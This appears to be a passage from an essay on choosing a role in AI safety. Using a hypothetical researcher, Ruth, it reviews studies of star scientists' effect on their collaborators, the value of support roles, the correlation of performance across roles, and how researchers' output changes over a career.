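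Fit rises only if people with better judgement also get more labour. A laboratory might give its best researchers larger computing budgets, or someone who spots errors quickly might supervise more agents. The table compares these cases, assuming that judgement and execution are independent and each have a spread of 0.6. These figures are invented, but together they give about the same inequality as in the physicists' career citations.

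| What agents do | Spread (σ) of output | Output of the top 1%, as a multiple of the average | Fit of the median researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| Execute equally well for everyone | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| The same, but researchers get agents in proportion to their judgement | 1.2 | 13 | 0.49 |

In the last row, a researcher with twice the judgement also has twice the labour, so she produces four times as much. That is probably too extreme, because extra agents become less useful once they have done the most promising experiments. If output grew only with the square root of labour, the spread would be 0.9, close to its starting value.

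If Ruth would be a median researcher, equal help from agents would bring her output closer to the average, while the unequal allocation would leave it at less than half the average, as the last two rows show.

The prediction that the gap will widen also assumes that people have time to judge what the agents produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. The company relied increasingly on automated review. It didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, though that is a crude test of quality.

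Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers checked about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If people check only a small part of the extra work, good judgement improves only that part, so a researcher who can spot errors gains less from having more agents.

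Review rates don't show whether the best AI researchers are pulling ahead. Finding out would require comparing individual researchers' output before and after they began using agents.

### Choosing a role when the tools are changing

A track record from before AI coding agents probably now predicts someone's fit for engineering less well. An engineer who was fast at writing code may lose much of her lead if agents write it for everyone. A useful work trial would let her use the tools she will have in the job, and would also test whether she builds the right thing and catches the agents' mistakes.

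Ruth's advantage in routine operations may shrink as well, because much of that work resembles customer support. If AI raised average output by 15% but didn't raise hers, her fit of 1.9 would fall to about 1.65. Policy work is more like the Kenyan experiment, because AI can draft ten amendments to a bill for any analyst, but the analyst still has to know which one a minister would accept. If Ruth is good at that, AI could increase her advantage in policy.

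## What leading scientists do for the output of those around them

A researcher's own record leaves out her help with other people's work. She may suggest the key experiment for a colleague's paper, or talk him out of a project that would have wasted two years. If leading researchers often do this, they contribute more than their publication counts show. Ruth might then do more good by working alongside or for one of them than her own output would show.

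To find out whether leading scientists raise their collaborators' output, economists have studied events that end a collaboration for reasons unrelated to the work, most often a death. If the survivors' output then falls below that of similar scientists whose collaborators lived, the dead scientist had probably been raising it. Comparing people who work with leading scientists to people who don't can't answer the question, because leading scientists tend to choose able collaborators.

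### When a star dies suddenly

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. These scientists belonged to an elite of about 10,000, roughly the top 5% of their profession by citations, grants, patents or prizes. The 112 had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties, about 47 per star. Azoulay and colleagues matched 5,064 of these coauthors to similar scientists whose star coauthors hadn't died. They weighted each paper by how often other researchers cite its journal.

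After a star scientist died, their coauthors' weighted output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Part of the fall was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, but output fell by 5.3% even excluding joint papers. The loss became clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

The average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier, so most had no joint project for the death to interrupt. Close and recent collaborators lost slightly more than the others, but the difference could easily be chance. Working on the same problems seems to have mattered more. The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17%, compared with 6.5% for the rest. (The paper gives 12.2% for the first group, which seems to be only the extra loss.)

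The pattern suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas rather than of favours. Their output fell no further if the star had sat on a grant-awarding panel or had been unusually well funded. It fell further if the star's work was very highly cited (11% compared with 3%), though that difference is less certain. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't test whether stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

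Younger coauthors lost the most, and those more than 25 years past their degree had no detectable loss. Someone early in her career therefore probably gains more from working with a star than an established researcher does.

A 5.3% loss is small next to the sevenfold lead of the most-cited physicists, but each star had an average of 47 coauthors. A star's death therefore reduced their combined output by about as much as 2.5 coauthors produced (47 × 0.053). The stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as their average coauthor, so by this rough count they contributed more by helping others than through their own papers. The 2.5 figure is too high, though, because it counts a lost paper twice if two of the coauthors would have written it together.

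### Helpful scientists and prolific ones

An average over all stars can hide large differences in how much each one helps others. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured helpfulness by how often a scientist was thanked in the acknowledgements of papers in *The Journal of Immunology*. He studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 and matched each with a similar one who hadn't died.

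Oettl classed a scientist as prolific if she had ever been in the top 5% for both citations and journal-weighted papers, and as helpful if she had ever been in the top 20% for acknowledgements in a year. In 1995, three acknowledgements were enough to reach the top 20%. The last column of the table covers only papers that the coauthors wrote without the dead scientist.

| Type of scientist | Number who died | Own papers, on average | Acknowledgements received, on average | Change in coauthors' journal-weighted output, relative to non-stars' coauthors |
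|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star (prolific and helpful) | 35 | 83 | 11.5 | −16% |
| Maven (helpful, but not prolific) | 28 | 28 | 3.3 | −14% |
| Lone wolf (prolific, but not especially helpful) | 17 | 59 | 0.9 | No clear change |
| Non-star | 69 | 23 | 0.4 | Baseline |

Being prolific does not, on its own, seem to have helped coauthors. When Oettl analysed the lone wolves separately, coauthors' output rose by 12% after a lone wolf died, perhaps because the collaboration had been taking up the coauthors' time. Mavens had published only a third as many papers as all-stars, but coauthors' output fell nearly as much after a maven's death as after an all-star's.

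Coauthors of all-stars and mavens wrote about as many papers as coauthors of non-stars, but the quality of their work fell. They published in less-cited journals, and their later work received 22% to 27% fewer citations.

These results are less certain than they look. There were only 17 lone wolves, and Oettl treated each pair of scientist and coauthor as separate evidence when calculating the margins of error. If one lone wolf's specialty was booming, dozens of his coauthors would have published more for that reason alone. Authors may also thank eminent colleagues out of deference, so acknowledgements may partly measure status.

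Still, a scientist can be helpful without having a strong record. Among immunologists in 1995, the correlation between acknowledgements and citations was only 0.17. If Ruth would write an average number of papers but be an exceptional critic of other people's drafts, her fit for research is above 1, although a publication count would put it at 1. When she chooses whom to work with, she could look at how often other researchers thank someone as well as at that person's own papers.

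### Collaborators and colleagues

Collaborators who aren't stars are hard to replace too. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared these inventors' 14,150 co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of living inventors of the same age with the same number of patent applications. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4% less than the comparison group, about $7,000 a year, and had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents.

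Most of the lost patents were ones the two would have invented together. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together longer or more recently. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually learn how to work with each other, and that a survivor has to learn this again with someone new.

Inventors who had only shared an employer with the dead inventor produced slightly more patents after the death, perhaps because they took over the dead inventor's resources or chances of promotion. The study covered 13,828 such coworkers in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees. Similarly, when stars at medical schools died, coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more output than coauthors elsewhere.

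The economist Fabian Waldinger found the same contrast when he studied the dismissal of Jewish scientists in Nazi Germany. Jaravel and colleagues report his finding that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. But according to Oettl, Waldinger found no effect on other scientists in the same department, even those with the same specialisation. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who studied Soviet mathematicians, also found that direct collaborators matter.

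So a desk near a famous researcher probably won't raise Ruth's output. She would have to work with him on the same problems.

Studies of collaborators leave out some of a star's possible effects on a department. A star may attract better recruits, for example, but their work isn't counted in the records of people who were already there. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) examines what happens when a star arrives, and treats recruitment in evolutionary biology as a separate channel from the effect on existing staff. *Superstar Extinction* also omits students who never obtained a faculty post. Former students who were already faculty when the star died lost no more output than other coauthors, but a student whose supervisor dies halfway through her PhD may lose far more.

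### Newcomers after a star's death

Other people gain some of what the coauthors lose. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at whole subfields after the deaths of 452 leading life scientists, about half of whom died after a long illness. They defined 3,076 subfields by the topics of each scientist's recent papers and compared them with 31,142 subfields of leading scientists who hadn't died.

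Papers in the subfield by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the rise outweighed the fall:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the 5.2% increase that the study estimated directly, although its margin of error includes zero.

The newcomers' work was often very good. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that were among the most-cited 1%, but almost the same number in the least-cited quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and their papers drew mainly on research from outside it.

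Stars apparently didn't keep non-collaborators out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a grant panel and only three edited a journal. Non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with 4% for other stars. Azoulay and colleagues think non-collaborators prefer not to challenge a dominant figure.

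The 5.2% doesn't show that a field is better off without its star, because the study excluded the star's own papers, including everything the star would have gone on to write. But it does mean that the output lost by 47 coauthors overstates the net loss to science, because other people partly or fully made up for it. The coauthors may also have moved to other topics, since their total output fell by only 8% in the earlier study, much less than the 21% fall within the star's subfields, though the two studies cover different deaths.

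How much of the lost output newcomers replace depends on how many people could enter the field. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, many of whom could move into a neighbouring topic. AI safety has far fewer researchers, so when a leading one leaves, that person's work may take longer to replace. But if a few prominent people set the agenda in a young field, they may discourage untried approaches. We don't know which effect is larger in AI safety.

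### The group behind one person's record

A leading scientist's record also includes a lot of other people's work. In the life sciences, the first author is usually the junior researcher who carried out the study, and the last author is the head of the laboratory. The all-stars in Oettl's study were first author on about 18% of their papers and last author on 55%, which gives a rough idea of who did the work.

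| Average number of papers | All-stars | Non-stars | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 83 | 23 | 3.6 |
| As last author | 45 | 8 | 5.5 |
| As first author | 15 | 6 | 2.4 |

The all-stars' lead is more than twice as large for papers where they headed the laboratory as for papers where they did most of the work themselves. They wrote only two or three papers alone. The size of their groups doesn't explain the whole difference, because their careers were also nine years longer on average, which gave them more time as head of a laboratory.

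Someone who publishes four times as much as her colleagues may therefore be only two or three times as productive in her own hands-on research. The rest of her lead depends on having a group and directing it well. Her skill at directing a group counts towards her fit for a job that comes with one, but much less for a job that doesn't.

Even if the top 10% of laboratory heads appear on a third of all papers, much of that output comes from students, junior researchers and technicians whose own records may look ordinary.

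### What a support role adds

The usual argument for supporting a star researcher is that a small percentage increase in a very large output is itself large. If a researcher produces 7.3 times the average, an assistant who raises her output by 10% by taking over her administrative work adds 0.73 of an average researcher's output. An assistant who raised it by 14% would add about as much as one average researcher produces.

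Ruth can't be sure whom to support, but she can predict an established researcher's output better than her own, because that researcher already has a record. If records predict later output as well as they did for the Polish professors, a researcher in the top 1% by record can be expected to produce about 3.6 times the average. Raising that researcher's output by 10% would add 0.36 of an average researcher's output, and Ruth would need to raise it by 28% to add as much as an average researcher produces. If she would otherwise be a median researcher, producing 0.68 of the average, 19% would be enough.

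These figures count the whole improvement as Ruth's contribution. If the person hired in her place would have raised the researcher's output by 8%, Ruth adds only the remaining 2 percentage points, or 0.07 of an average researcher. Replaceability reduces her contribution as a researcher too, but it may matter especially in support work if many people could do the job well.

As in the O-ring model, a strong colleague makes the job more important but doesn't improve Ruth's fit for it. Her fit is 10 divided by 8, or 1.25, whether she assists a star or an average researcher. Working with a star becomes a reason for Ruth in particular to take the job if she would be much better at it than the next candidate, or if the post would otherwise stay empty.

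None of these natural experiments followed technicians, laboratory managers or assistants, so they offer only indirect evidence on how replaceable support staff are. The closest evidence comes from Oettl, who sorted the acknowledgements by the kind of help received. The table shows how much more coauthors' output fell when the scientist who died had been especially helpful in each way.

| Kind of help | Additional fall in coauthors' output |
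|---|---|
| Ideas, criticism and advice | 15% |
| Tests and tools | 14%, but imprecise |
| Materials such as cells and antibodies | 10% |
| Technical assistance | 4%, not distinguishable from zero |

This fits the idea that technical assistance is easier to hire than good criticism. But the margin of error for technical assistance runs from a 17% fall to a 10% rise, so technical assistance could matter as much as advice. The scientists who died were also authors with their own research, so losing a full-time technician might disrupt a laboratory much more.

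The inventors' earnings show a similar pattern. When an inventor in the top quarter by earnings died, a co-inventor in the bottom quarter lost about $6,600 a year. When an inventor in the bottom quarter died, a co-inventor in the top quarter gained about $900, which could easily be due to chance. Junior partners therefore seem easier to replace than senior ones, but earnings are a crude measure of this because a senior inventor who gets less done may keep the same salary for years.

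Support staff are most likely to increase a leading researcher's output when they remove whatever is limiting it. A researcher with ten good ideas and nobody to test them could get twice as much done with a skilled engineer, while another assistant might add almost nothing. Operations staff can have a similar effect if the researcher spends two days a week on hiring and budgets. If she already has a competent team, another hire would probably change little, however brilliant she is.

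### Counting joint work twice

Several people can each be necessary for the same result, so their individual contributions can add up to more than their total output. Suppose a researcher, an engineer and an operations manager together produce 10 units of good work a year. The team would produce 2 units without the researcher, 5 without the engineer and 6 without the manager. If each person's contribution is the output that would be lost without them, the contributions are 8, 5 and 4, which add up to 17.

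| Person who leaves | Output of the other two | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2 | 8 |
| Engineer | 5 | 5 |
| Operations manager | 6 | 4 |

The three losses add up to 17, although the team produces only 10. Each figure is correct if one person leaves, nobody replaces her and the other two stay. A person deciding whether to leave can reasonably start from her own figure and adjust it for whoever would replace her. But a funder who added up the three figures would overestimate the team's output by 70%.

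The same mistake is possible with the evidence on stars. The coauthors' combined loss is 47 × 8.2%, or about 3.9 times what one of them produces, if joint papers are included, and about 2.5 times if they are not. The difference of 1.4 consists of papers already in the star's own record, so adding the star's output to the larger figure counts them twice.

Ruth could make a similar error by measuring her two options differently. If she credits herself with everything a research team produces when she runs its operations, but only with her own papers when she does research, operations will look better than it is. If she has already counted a star researcher's productivity in the importance of the operations job, she can't count it again in her own fit for it.

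## How one person's performance varies between roles

Suppose Anna produces a hundred times as much useful research as Ben. Nobody can tell from this how much either would gain by moving to a policy job, because Anna might be just as far ahead of Ben there or no better than average.

The cross-role correlation (ρ) measures how closely a person's standing in one role matches their standing in another. It is close to 1 if general abilities such as intelligence and drive determine output everywhere, and low if each role depends mostly on its own skills. Fit matters little when ρ is close to 1 and more when it is low. The table shows what a person at the 99th percentile in one role could expect in another, assuming that standings in both follow a bell curve.

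| Cross-role correlation (ρ) | Expected percentile in the other role | Chance of being in the top 10% there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 10% |
| 0.3 | 76th | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88th | 45% |
| 0.7 | 95th | 69% |
| 0.9 | 98th | 97% |

### What general traits contribute

Employers' selection tests give a rough idea of how much general traits link performance in different jobs. In the meta-analysis that 80,000 Hours reports, tests of cognitive ability correlate at 0.31 with job performance, and tests of conscientiousness at 0.25. If intelligence were the only trait linking performance in two jobs, the correlation between them would be 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10. Conscientiousness would add about 0.06 if it is unrelated to intelligence, for a total of about 0.16. At that correlation, someone at the 99th percentile in one job could expect to be at about the 65th in the other.

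That estimate is probably too low for AI safety roles. The tests don't measure other traits that help in most jobs, such as ambition and good health. The meta-analysis also covers all kinds of work, and cognitive ability may matter more in complex jobs. If it correlated at 0.5 with performance in both research and policy, it alone would contribute 0.25 to the correlation between the two. Some learned skills also carry over. A researcher who writes clearly will probably write clear briefings too.

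### Top sellers who became managers

Measuring ρ directly requires observing the same people in two jobs. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) did this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* with 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for excelling at their current job, whether or not they will be good at the next one.

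Benson and colleagues judged managers by their effect on their subordinates' sales. Many salespeople worked under several managers, so the researchers could compare the same person's sales under each of them, after adjusting for the firm's overall performance that month. A manager therefore got no credit for inheriting a strong team.

Better sellers made slightly worse managers. Managers who had sold twice as much before promotion had subordinates who sold 6.1% less. The study's figures imply a correlation of about −0.13 between selling and managing, with a margin of error from −0.26 to roughly zero. Within the same firm and month, a seller at the 75th percentile sold 11.5 times as much as one at the 25th, though part of that gap must reflect territories and products. If both became managers, the the better seller's subordinates would sell about 19% less than the other's.

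But these figures cover only the people firms promoted, which can badly distort a correlation. A top seller may be promoted for her sales alone, while a weak seller usually needs to show obvious promise as a manager. Suppose skill at selling is unrelated to skill at managing, and firms promote the 4% of workers (the actual share) with the highest combined standing in the two. Among those promoted, the correlation would be about −0.77. Under the same rule, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as −0.13, the figure in the data.

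Real firms can't see managerial talent that clearly, so the actual distortion is probably much smaller. Benson and colleagues also tried to correct for it. They used months in which a firm promoted unusually many people, including some it would normally have passed over, to help estimate how workers who never became managers would have performed in the role. In the corrected estimates, better sellers were still worse managers. The average teammate whom a firm passed over would have raised subordinates' sales by an estimated 12% more than the person it promoted, and the best candidate on the team by about 30% more. The correction rests on statistical assumptions, so ρ could be somewhat above zero, but 0.7 seems hard to reconcile with these estimates.

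Firms may have had good reasons to promote their best salespeople anyway. The prospect of promotion motivates people, and workers who had outsold a promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later. But a promotion offer is weak evidence that the person who gets it will manage well. An AI safety organisation that makes its best researcher head of a team may partly be rewarding her for her research.

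Some parts of a sales record did seem to predict good management. Sellers who had shared deals with more colleagues tended to become better managers, although this evidence is weaker. Ruth should probably look for past work that most resembles the new job. If she has organised a conference, that may be a better guide to her fit for operations than her grades or papers.

### The same job at another employer

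A person's performance can change when she does the same job for a different employer. In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) followed research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who moved to another employer did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years.

The published version of *Can They Take It With Them?* shows that the decline was largest for stars who moved to a less capable firm or left their teammates behind. Stars who moved between equally capable firms recovered after two years. Those who joined a more capable firm, or brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

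Part of any star's record is luck, so some stars would have declined even if they had stayed. Those who joined better firms should have been just as prone to this decline, but their performance didn't fall significantly. Better resources may have offset the effect. Still, the pattern suggests that part of a star's performance came from her firm and team.

The two-year dip looks like a temporary effect of moving, because the analysts eventually did as well as before. A temporary loss matters less the longer someone stays. If Ruth got only half as much done as usual in her first two years in a new role, she would lose a year's output, which is 5% of the total over 20 years but 20% over five. If she got less done because the new employer was weaker or the role didn't suit her, the loss would continue for as long as she stayed.

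The analysts did the same work before and after the move, so this study can't be used to estimate ρ. It does show how easily someone could misjudge ρ from career histories. If an excellent researcher becomes a mediocre policy analyst at a badly run organisation, the cause may be the organisation rather than a lack of talent for policy.

### Scientists who change topic

Scientists who change topic keep the same kind of job, but some of their knowledge becomes less useful. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how far the new work of scientists and inventors departed from their earlier work, and found that the further they moved, the less impact the new work had.

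It is unclear how much of this penalty lasts. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the same research under an earlier title, praises the data but suggests that the rewards of a pivot may come later. It also questions the use of journals rather than fields, and says the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention.

Changing fields puts researchers at a disadvantage even before they have built a reputation. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are less likely to get in, though a recommendation from someone who publishes in that discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Pivoters who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

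The outsiders' lower graduation rate suggests that admissions committees had noticed a real weakness, perhaps a lack of training in the field. If the committees had simply been prejudiced against outsiders, the ones they admitted should have been unusually good, because they had met a higher standard. Outsiders might catch up with time, but a student who leaves before then doesn't benefit. Some may also have left for a better job.

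*Become a better you* (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares the citations to each scientist's early and late papers, and finds that those who changed direction most also improved most. The pattern was the same in every case examined, which is evidence against the explanation that these scientists moved to fashionable fields where every paper gets more citations. A simpler explanation is that people whose early papers did badly have more reason to leave their topic and more room to improve, and some of them would have improved without moving.

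A pivot can also help because the field has changed. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists over 20 years. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier methods at recognising images, and deep learning soon displaced much of the statistical work these scientists knew. Those who stayed closer to their old topics published more papers, but after the change their papers had less impact. Previously successful scientists adapted more slowly.

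The most able scientists may have recognised the new methods first, so this doesn't isolate the effect of moving on a person's performance. Bao and colleagues do say that the results hold after accounting for topic popularity and for people dropping out of the data. Methods also change quickly in AI safety, so the result is a reason to give less weight to an old track record. A researcher who led the field with one generation of methods may have little advantage with the next, even if her job title never changes.

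These studies don't give a direct value for ρ either, because everyone in them was doing research. They suggest that part of a researcher's standing depends on knowing her topic. That knowledge would presumably count for even less in an operations job, but it might still be useful in policy if the law in question concerns the systems she used to study.

### Wages and mismatched skills

Economists have studied how well people match their jobs across the whole labour market, using wages to measure performance. *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch* (Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues, 2020) used American records that follow people from one occupation to the next, and compared the mix of skills each occupation requires with the worker's ability to learn those skills. Moving from the worst-matched tenth to the best-matched tenth could make a worker's wages about 11% higher each year for the rest of their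 career.

An 11% wage difference is small next to the gaps in research output. If output differed by only as much as pay, most people would do about equally well in any job they might realistically hold, which would suggest that ρ is high. But pay can vary less than output. In Shockley's laboratories, people who produced ten times as much earned only 50% to 100% more. If pay everywhere were that compressed, an 11% wage gap would correspond to producing 1.4 to 1.8 times as much. Pay in most jobs is probably less compressed, so the true ratio may be lower.

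Guvenen and colleagues also found that mismatched workers learned fewer skills, which lowered their wages in later occupations. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2017) likewise assume in their model that skills grow with use and fade without it. If so, a person who works in only one of two roles will tend to get better at that role and worse at the other. After ten years in operations, Ruth's standing as a researcher could be much lower than it is today, so moving back would be harder than choosing research now.

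How well a person's talents match the job also matters between jobs in the same occupation. Fredriksson, Hensvik and Skans (2018), in *Mismatch of Talent*, compared the talents of new hires with those of long-serving workers doing the same job. The 2015 version of *Mismatch of Talent* explains that people tend to stay in jobs that reward their particular talents, so the talents of long-serving workers show which ones a job needs. New hires whose talents differed from those of the long-serving workers were more likely to leave.

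Fredriksson, Hensvik and Nordström Skans (2015) found that mismatch had no effect on the starting wages of inexperienced hires, so employers and inexperienced workers apparently can't see it in advance. For experienced hires, a worse match meant lower starting pay. Most of the learning about mismatch happened within a year. Someone who can't tell from the outside how well a role will suit her may therefore learn much of what she needs to know from a year in the job, although the analysts who took two years to recover suggest that she could give up too early.

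Different talents pay off in different jobs, even within one occupation, so ρ must be below 1. Neither study gives a number that would narrow the range much further.

### People choose the jobs that suit them

All of this evidence has the same weakness, because people tend to move to jobs they expect to suit them. Fredriksson and colleagues found that workers sort themselves by their relative strengths. The people who never tried policy may therefore have been much worse at it than those who did. If so, studies of movers understate how much a badly chosen move would reduce performance, and even the worst-matched tenth of workers are probably in jobs that suit them better than a random one would.

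The bias can also go in the opposite direction. People often leave a job because it is going badly, and an analyst who senses that her best years are over has good reason to accept an offer while her record still looks impressive. Her results would then fall after the move, but the move would not be the cause.

Ruth's fit also depends on how other people sort themselves into jobs, because her rivals for a job have chosen it too. Suppose people's standings in research and operations are unrelated, and everyone takes the job in which they stand higher. The average person in each job is then at about the 71st percentile of everyone who could have done it. Ruth could therefore be much better at operations than at research, and well above the median of everyone who could work in operations, but still have a fit below 1 among operations staff.

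### Measuring the correlation in AI safety

None of these studies followed people moving between AI safety research, engineering, policy and operations. The closest comparison is sales and management, where ρ seems to be near zero, though the raw data are also consistent with a high value if firms were good at identifying who would manage well. Research and engineering overlap a lot, so ρ is probably higher between them than between research and operations. A ρ of 0.2 to 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for research and operations, and perhaps for research and policy, but the evidence doesn't rule out 0.1 or 0.6.

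A few hundred applicants to a training programme would be enough for a better study. Each would do paid sample tasks in all four roles, such as analysing an experiment, fixing code, writing a briefing on a bill and planning a hiring round. People who work in each role would grade the results without knowing who produced them or how the applicant did on the other tasks. Because everyone would do every task, applicants couldn't avoid the roles they expected to be bad at.

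One task per role would not be enough. About half of the variation in programmers' speed on a single task was within the same programmer, and if the other tasks are equally noisy, a true ρ of 0.6 would appear as only 0.3. With four tasks per role, it would appear as 0.48, and the researchers could correct for the remaining noise. They would then need about 230 applicants to estimate the observed correlation to within 0.1. At half a day per task, each applicant would need eight working days.

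The graders should estimate the value of each piece of work as a multiple of the average. Ranks would be enough to calculate a correlation, but the formula for choosing a role also depends on how much performance varies within each job.

Half-day tasks can't distinguish a lasting difference in fit from inexperience. A physicist who writes a clumsy briefing today may write excellent ones after a year in a ministry. To measure lasting differences, a fellowship programme could randomly assign each person to a role for one year, then move everyone to a different role for the second. Comparing people's results from the last few months of each placement would exclude most of the time they spent settling in.

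## Age and career stage of researchers' best work

A person's place in the distribution may depend on when in their career someone measures it, even within one role. If researchers do their best work by 30, a brilliant 25-year-old is already near her peak, but if the best work can come at any age, her first few papers are much weaker evidence about the rest of her career.

### The early peak

In 1953 the psychologist Harvey Lehman described how creative output rises quickly to a fairly early peak and then slowly declines, a pattern that many later studies repeated. Dean Simonton, another psychologist, suggested in 1997 that people gradually use up a fixed stock of ideas. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) mention two other explanations, which are declining mental ability and competition from younger, better-trained researchers. Scientific American quotes Einstein as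 saying that anyone who hasn't made a great contribution to science by 30 never will.

That may have been roughly true of physics in Einstein's day. In *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) studied how old laureates were when they did the work behind 525 Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine between 1901 and 2008. Laureates in all three fields have tended to do this work at older ages over time, with exceptions such as the quantum mechanics of the 1920s and 1930s. These ages varied much more over time than between fields. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* puts the average age at the prize-winning work at 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine.

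Jones and Weinberg link the changes to the length of scientists' training and to the share of theoretical work. Experimenters usually need more accumulated knowledge than theorists, who can sometimes overturn an accepted idea with one new argument. AI safety is a young field with less to learn before contributing, so by this reasoning people might do important work in it early in their careers. But much of the field is experimental, and it draws on machine learning, which has a large literature.

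Data on Nobel laureates also understate the age at which scientists do great work. Laureates waited about 17 years on average between the work and the prize, and the committees don't choose people who have died, so a chemist who makes a great discovery at 75 will rarely live long enough to win.

### The best paper can come at any point

Simonton also argued that each piece of work has about the same chance of being important, whenever in a career it appears. If so, most great work comes early only because researchers produce most of their work early, not because their later work is worse.

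Sinatra and colleagues identified the most-cited paper of each long-career physicist and looked at its position among all that physicist's papers. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, a pattern they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won it for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. Kenneth Wilson's most-cited paper was the 17th of his 48.

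Most of the physicists did publish their most-cited paper in their first 20 years. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and left the publication dates alone. The best papers then fell in almost exactly the same years as before, so the early peak came from when people published and not from when they were at their best. (The drop after 20 years is partly an effect of the sample, which includes many careers that lasted little longer than that.)

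Suppose a scientist writes 30 equally promising papers over 30 years, 15 in the first decade, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. Each paper has a 1 in 30 chance of being her best, so the chance that her best paper comes in the first decade is 50%, compared with 33% for the second and 17% for the third. Her career has an early peak even though a paper from her last year is as likely to be her best as one from her first. If she wrote 10 papers in every decade, her best paper would be equally likely to come in any of them.

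The rule has exceptions. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel-winning papers are not randomly placed in the laureates' careers, perhaps because the long wait for the prize favours early work. The laureates' three most-cited other papers followed the rule. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the rule held in every sample except professors whose careers were aligned by the year they got tenure (a permanent post).

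It may also hold only for citations. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) measured how far a paper replaces the work it builds on by checking whether later papers cite it more than they cite its references. Among physicists and computer scientists with careers of at least 20 years, the timing of the most innovative paper by this measure was not entirely random.

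### Hot streaks

A scientist's best papers may each appear at a random point in their career, but they tend to appear close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* covers 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. The pattern was almost as strong for artists, judged by auction prices, and directors, judged by audience ratings.

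The study explains this with a model in which a person works at her usual level, rises to a higher one during a "hot streak" and then falls back. By this model, 90% of scientists have at least one hot streak, and about two-thirds of those have only one. A streak typically lasts about 3.7 years, or a fifth of the career, and can begin at any point. The timing of a scientist's best paper looks random because that paper usually belongs to a streak, and streaks begin at random.

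During a streak, scientists published better papers than usual, but not more of them. Counting papers would therefore not reveal a streak, and anyone judging by recent successes could easily mistake it for the scientist's normal level. Suppose a paper is twice as likely to be a hit during a streak as outside one, and a fifth of researchers are in a streak at any time. Then a third of the researchers with a hit this year are in a streak, and most of that third will return to their usual level within a few years. An AI safety organisation that hires people for one outstanding recent paper should expect some of them to do less well later, even if the job suits them.

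### Averages and individual careers

Computer science is closer to AI safety than physics is. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) combined the publication records of 2,453 computer science professors with their hiring dates. On average, the professors' annual output rose until about the fifth year after they were hired, fell somewhat over the next five years, and then stayed level.

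Way and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to each of the 1,091 careers that had lasted between 10 and 25 years. Only about 20% followed that curve, with an early rise and then a slower decline. Professors' most productive year was most often their fifth, but some peaked in their first year and others in their latest.

Some of this variety must be chance. A professor who averages four papers a year will write two in some years and six in others, which can hide a gradual rise or fall. Two lines fitted the data clearly better than one for only a third of the careers. Many professors may also have been too early in their careers to show a decline. In *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023), 65% of senior researchers followed the standard curve, a much larger share than among younger ones.

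The peak in year five may also be due more to the tenure deadline than to age, because most universities decide on tenure shortly afterwards. A researcher at an AI safety non-profit has no such deadline, so her output may peak at a different time or not at all.

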